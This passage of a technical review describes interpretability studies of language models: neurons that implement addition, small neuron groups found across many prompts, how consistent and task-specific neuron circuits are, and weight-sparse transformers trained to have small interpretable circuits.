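Each pair gives the position of a clock hand that goes round once every T steps. Feucht and colleagues found hands with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The hand with period 10 gives the last digit of the sum, so its position is the same for 4 and 14. The hand with period 20 is half a turn further round for 14 than for 4, so the two hands together distinguish these sums.

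The output vectors of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of layer 18, point along these directions. These neurons form separate clusters, and each cluster computes one hand. Each neuron's activation also rises and falls with the sum, at the same period as the hand it contributes to. This match between what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream makes the explanation more convincing than describing either one alone.

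The transplants changed directions in the residual stream, so they are more direct evidence for the mechanism than for these 28 neurons as a set. In another test, Feucht and colleagues moved the clock hands to new positions, which shifted the answers as predicted. But they had to make the hands ten times their normal length, perhaps because other signals in the model also carry the result.

### Groups found without choosing a task

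In all these studies, the researchers chose a task and then looked for the neurons involved. Shilov and colleagues instead started by using software to group neurons that repeatedly had high scores together across ten million varied prompts. They then examined what each group of up to 128 neurons does. One group has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 and supports addition.

Another group promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, are enough to show the effect. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top word is "essential", but removing the group changes it to "crucial". On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons produced a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the normal prediction, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

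The researchers also tested whether the six neurons are sufficient. Of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, they kept only these six and four others that rank highly on a large share of all prompts. The median divergence was only 0.053. The six are therefore sufficient only together with the other four and all the layers that the researchers left intact. Three of those four are also among the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded by hand, so two separate studies found the same three general-purpose neurons.

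To see how the six neurons act together, Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of them on 100 prompts for which the group had passed the tests of necessity and sufficiency. In each case, all other neurons in the six layers were already off, except the four general-purpose ones.

| Members of the "an" group still active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
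| Only 11888 (layer 14) and 3846 (layer 5) | 0.07 |
| Only 3846 and 14182 (layer 12) | About 0.2 |
| Only 11888 | 0.68 |
| All except 11888 and 3846 | 0.65 |
| All except 11888, 3846 and 14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one neuron makes practically no difference, but removing all six destroys the prediction. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The votes are unequal, since neuron 11888 alone can restore most of the prediction, but the other five can replace it. Its measured effect therefore depends on the order in which the neurons are switched back on. Switching it on first lowers the divergence by 3.88, from 4.56 to 0.68, while switching it on last lowers the divergence by about 0.01 at most.

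By contrast, the group that copies names from earlier in a text depends heavily on one of its seven neurons, which are in layers 23 to 27. If a text has mentioned a file called "Delta.exe", the model can later repeat "Delta", but without the group it continues with a generic word such as "location". In the subset test, removing only neuron 6134 of layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six could not replace it.

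That test, too, began with nearly all the other neurons in the group's layers switched off. In the intact model, some of those neurons might partly make up for the loss of neuron 6134, so removing it could have a smaller effect. The neuron also cannot be the only source of the copied name, because the name changes from text to text. Attention heads that copy earlier words may supply it, but Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the group works with such heads.

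### How many predictions such groups explain

For 10.3% of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found at least one group that was necessary and sufficient in the sense of their tests. The criterion is weak, because explaining the contribution of one of the model's 32 layers is enough. Stricter criteria lower the figure:

| Requirement | Share of prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
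| At least one layer, with a group of 16 neurons or fewer | 6.7% |
| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |

Some of the 10.3% is due to chance, since shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts in the smaller test of attribution scores. That 3% baseline does not apply to the rows for four or twelve layers. Chance successes are probably rarer there because one group has to pass the tests across several layers at once.

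Most of the explained predictions are also simple. The researchers had a language model classify the groups from one setting of the grouping software, which together explained at most 5.7% of prompts. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 31.3% of the explained prompts, and the suppression of particular words another 19.6%. Retrieval and computation, which includes copying and arithmetic, made up 2.9% of the explained prompts, or less than 0.2% of all prompts. Grammar accounted for 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the explained prompts, because a few groups apply to many sentences.

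The method could make these figures too low. It scores and removes neurons only at the last token of a prompt, so it misses groups that work across several positions. At each setting, the software assigns each neuron to only one group, although a neuron may take part in several behaviours. Shilov and colleagues therefore do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit. Still, the evidence so far suggests that small groups explain part of the processing for a minority of predictions. For the other prompts, nobody knows whether such groups exist.

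### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that represents how a model does a task should meet two further conditions. It should contain much the same neurons on every example of the task, and removing it should harm that task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both conditions in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores as that example's circuit. The units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. They measured consistency as

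reuse = units in both the task's circuit and the example's circuit / units in the example's circuit

averaged over the examples. They calculated it once for individual neurons and once for larger components, which were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. For specificity, they compared the accuracy lost on a task when they removed its own circuit with the average loss when they removed the circuits of the other five tasks.

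| | Neurons | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 88.6% |
| Median reuse, relevance patching | 4.5% | 78.4% |
| Extra loss from the task's own circuit, integrated gradients | 29.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Extra loss from the task's own circuit, relevance patching | 26.8 points | 5.4 points |

Neuron circuits are thus specific but not consistent, and component circuits are the reverse. Components recur so often because most tasks depend on the same feed-forward blocks, and removing those blocks harms performance across tasks. The smallest set of neurons that Li and Subramani studied has 229,376 neurons, and one example's circuit contains about 22,900 of them. At the median reuse, only 900 to 1,000 of those 22,900 would also be in the task's circuit. Removing the task's circuit usually lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of random neurons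 did. But the shared neurons are a small part of the high-scoring neurons on any one example, so a list of neurons for a task may leave out most of those that mattered for a particular answer.

This seems to conflict with the result for the 200 agreement neurons, which worked on sentences not used to select them. Circuit size may explain part of the difference. An example's circuit of 22,900 neurons includes many with low scores, whose ranks could easily change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tried the top 1%, and neurons were still much less consistent than components. But the top 1% is still about 2,300 neurons, more than ten times as many as in the agreement circuit.

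The tasks also differ. Arora and colleagues built and tested each agreement circuit on sentences with the subject and verb always in the same positions, whereas two science questions may share almost no words. The uniform sentences could explain why so few neurons were enough, and the result may not extend to ordinary writing, where sentences vary. The "an" group is better evidence about ordinary writing, because its 8,000 prompts came from varied texts and shared only their last word.

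The choice of attribution method also changes the explanation. The circuits that integrated gradients and relevance patching found for the same task shared, on average, only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits of features learned by autoencoders were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Some of the inconsistency may come from the model itself, if it uses different neurons for different examples of what people regard as one task.

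### Networks trained to have small circuits

Instead of searching an ordinary network for small circuits, researchers can train a network that has to use them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

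The models were tested on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two options for the next token. For each task, software searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

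The circuit for closing a string of text in Python has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A string that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. In the first layer, one neuron is active for both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Unlike the list of 200 agreement neurons, this circuit explains every step between the opening mark and the prediction.

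A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. With invented numbers, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested longer lists and found this error, which also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting an error that nobody had yet observed is a harder test of an explanation than accounting for the examples that the researchers used to find the circuit.

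*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also wrote the 20 tasks themselves and chose three simple-looking circuits to interpret by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. To explain an existing model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps that translate between the two models' activations. Their results with this method are preliminary, and any explanation it produces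 would depend on how accurately the sparse model reproduces the original's calculations.
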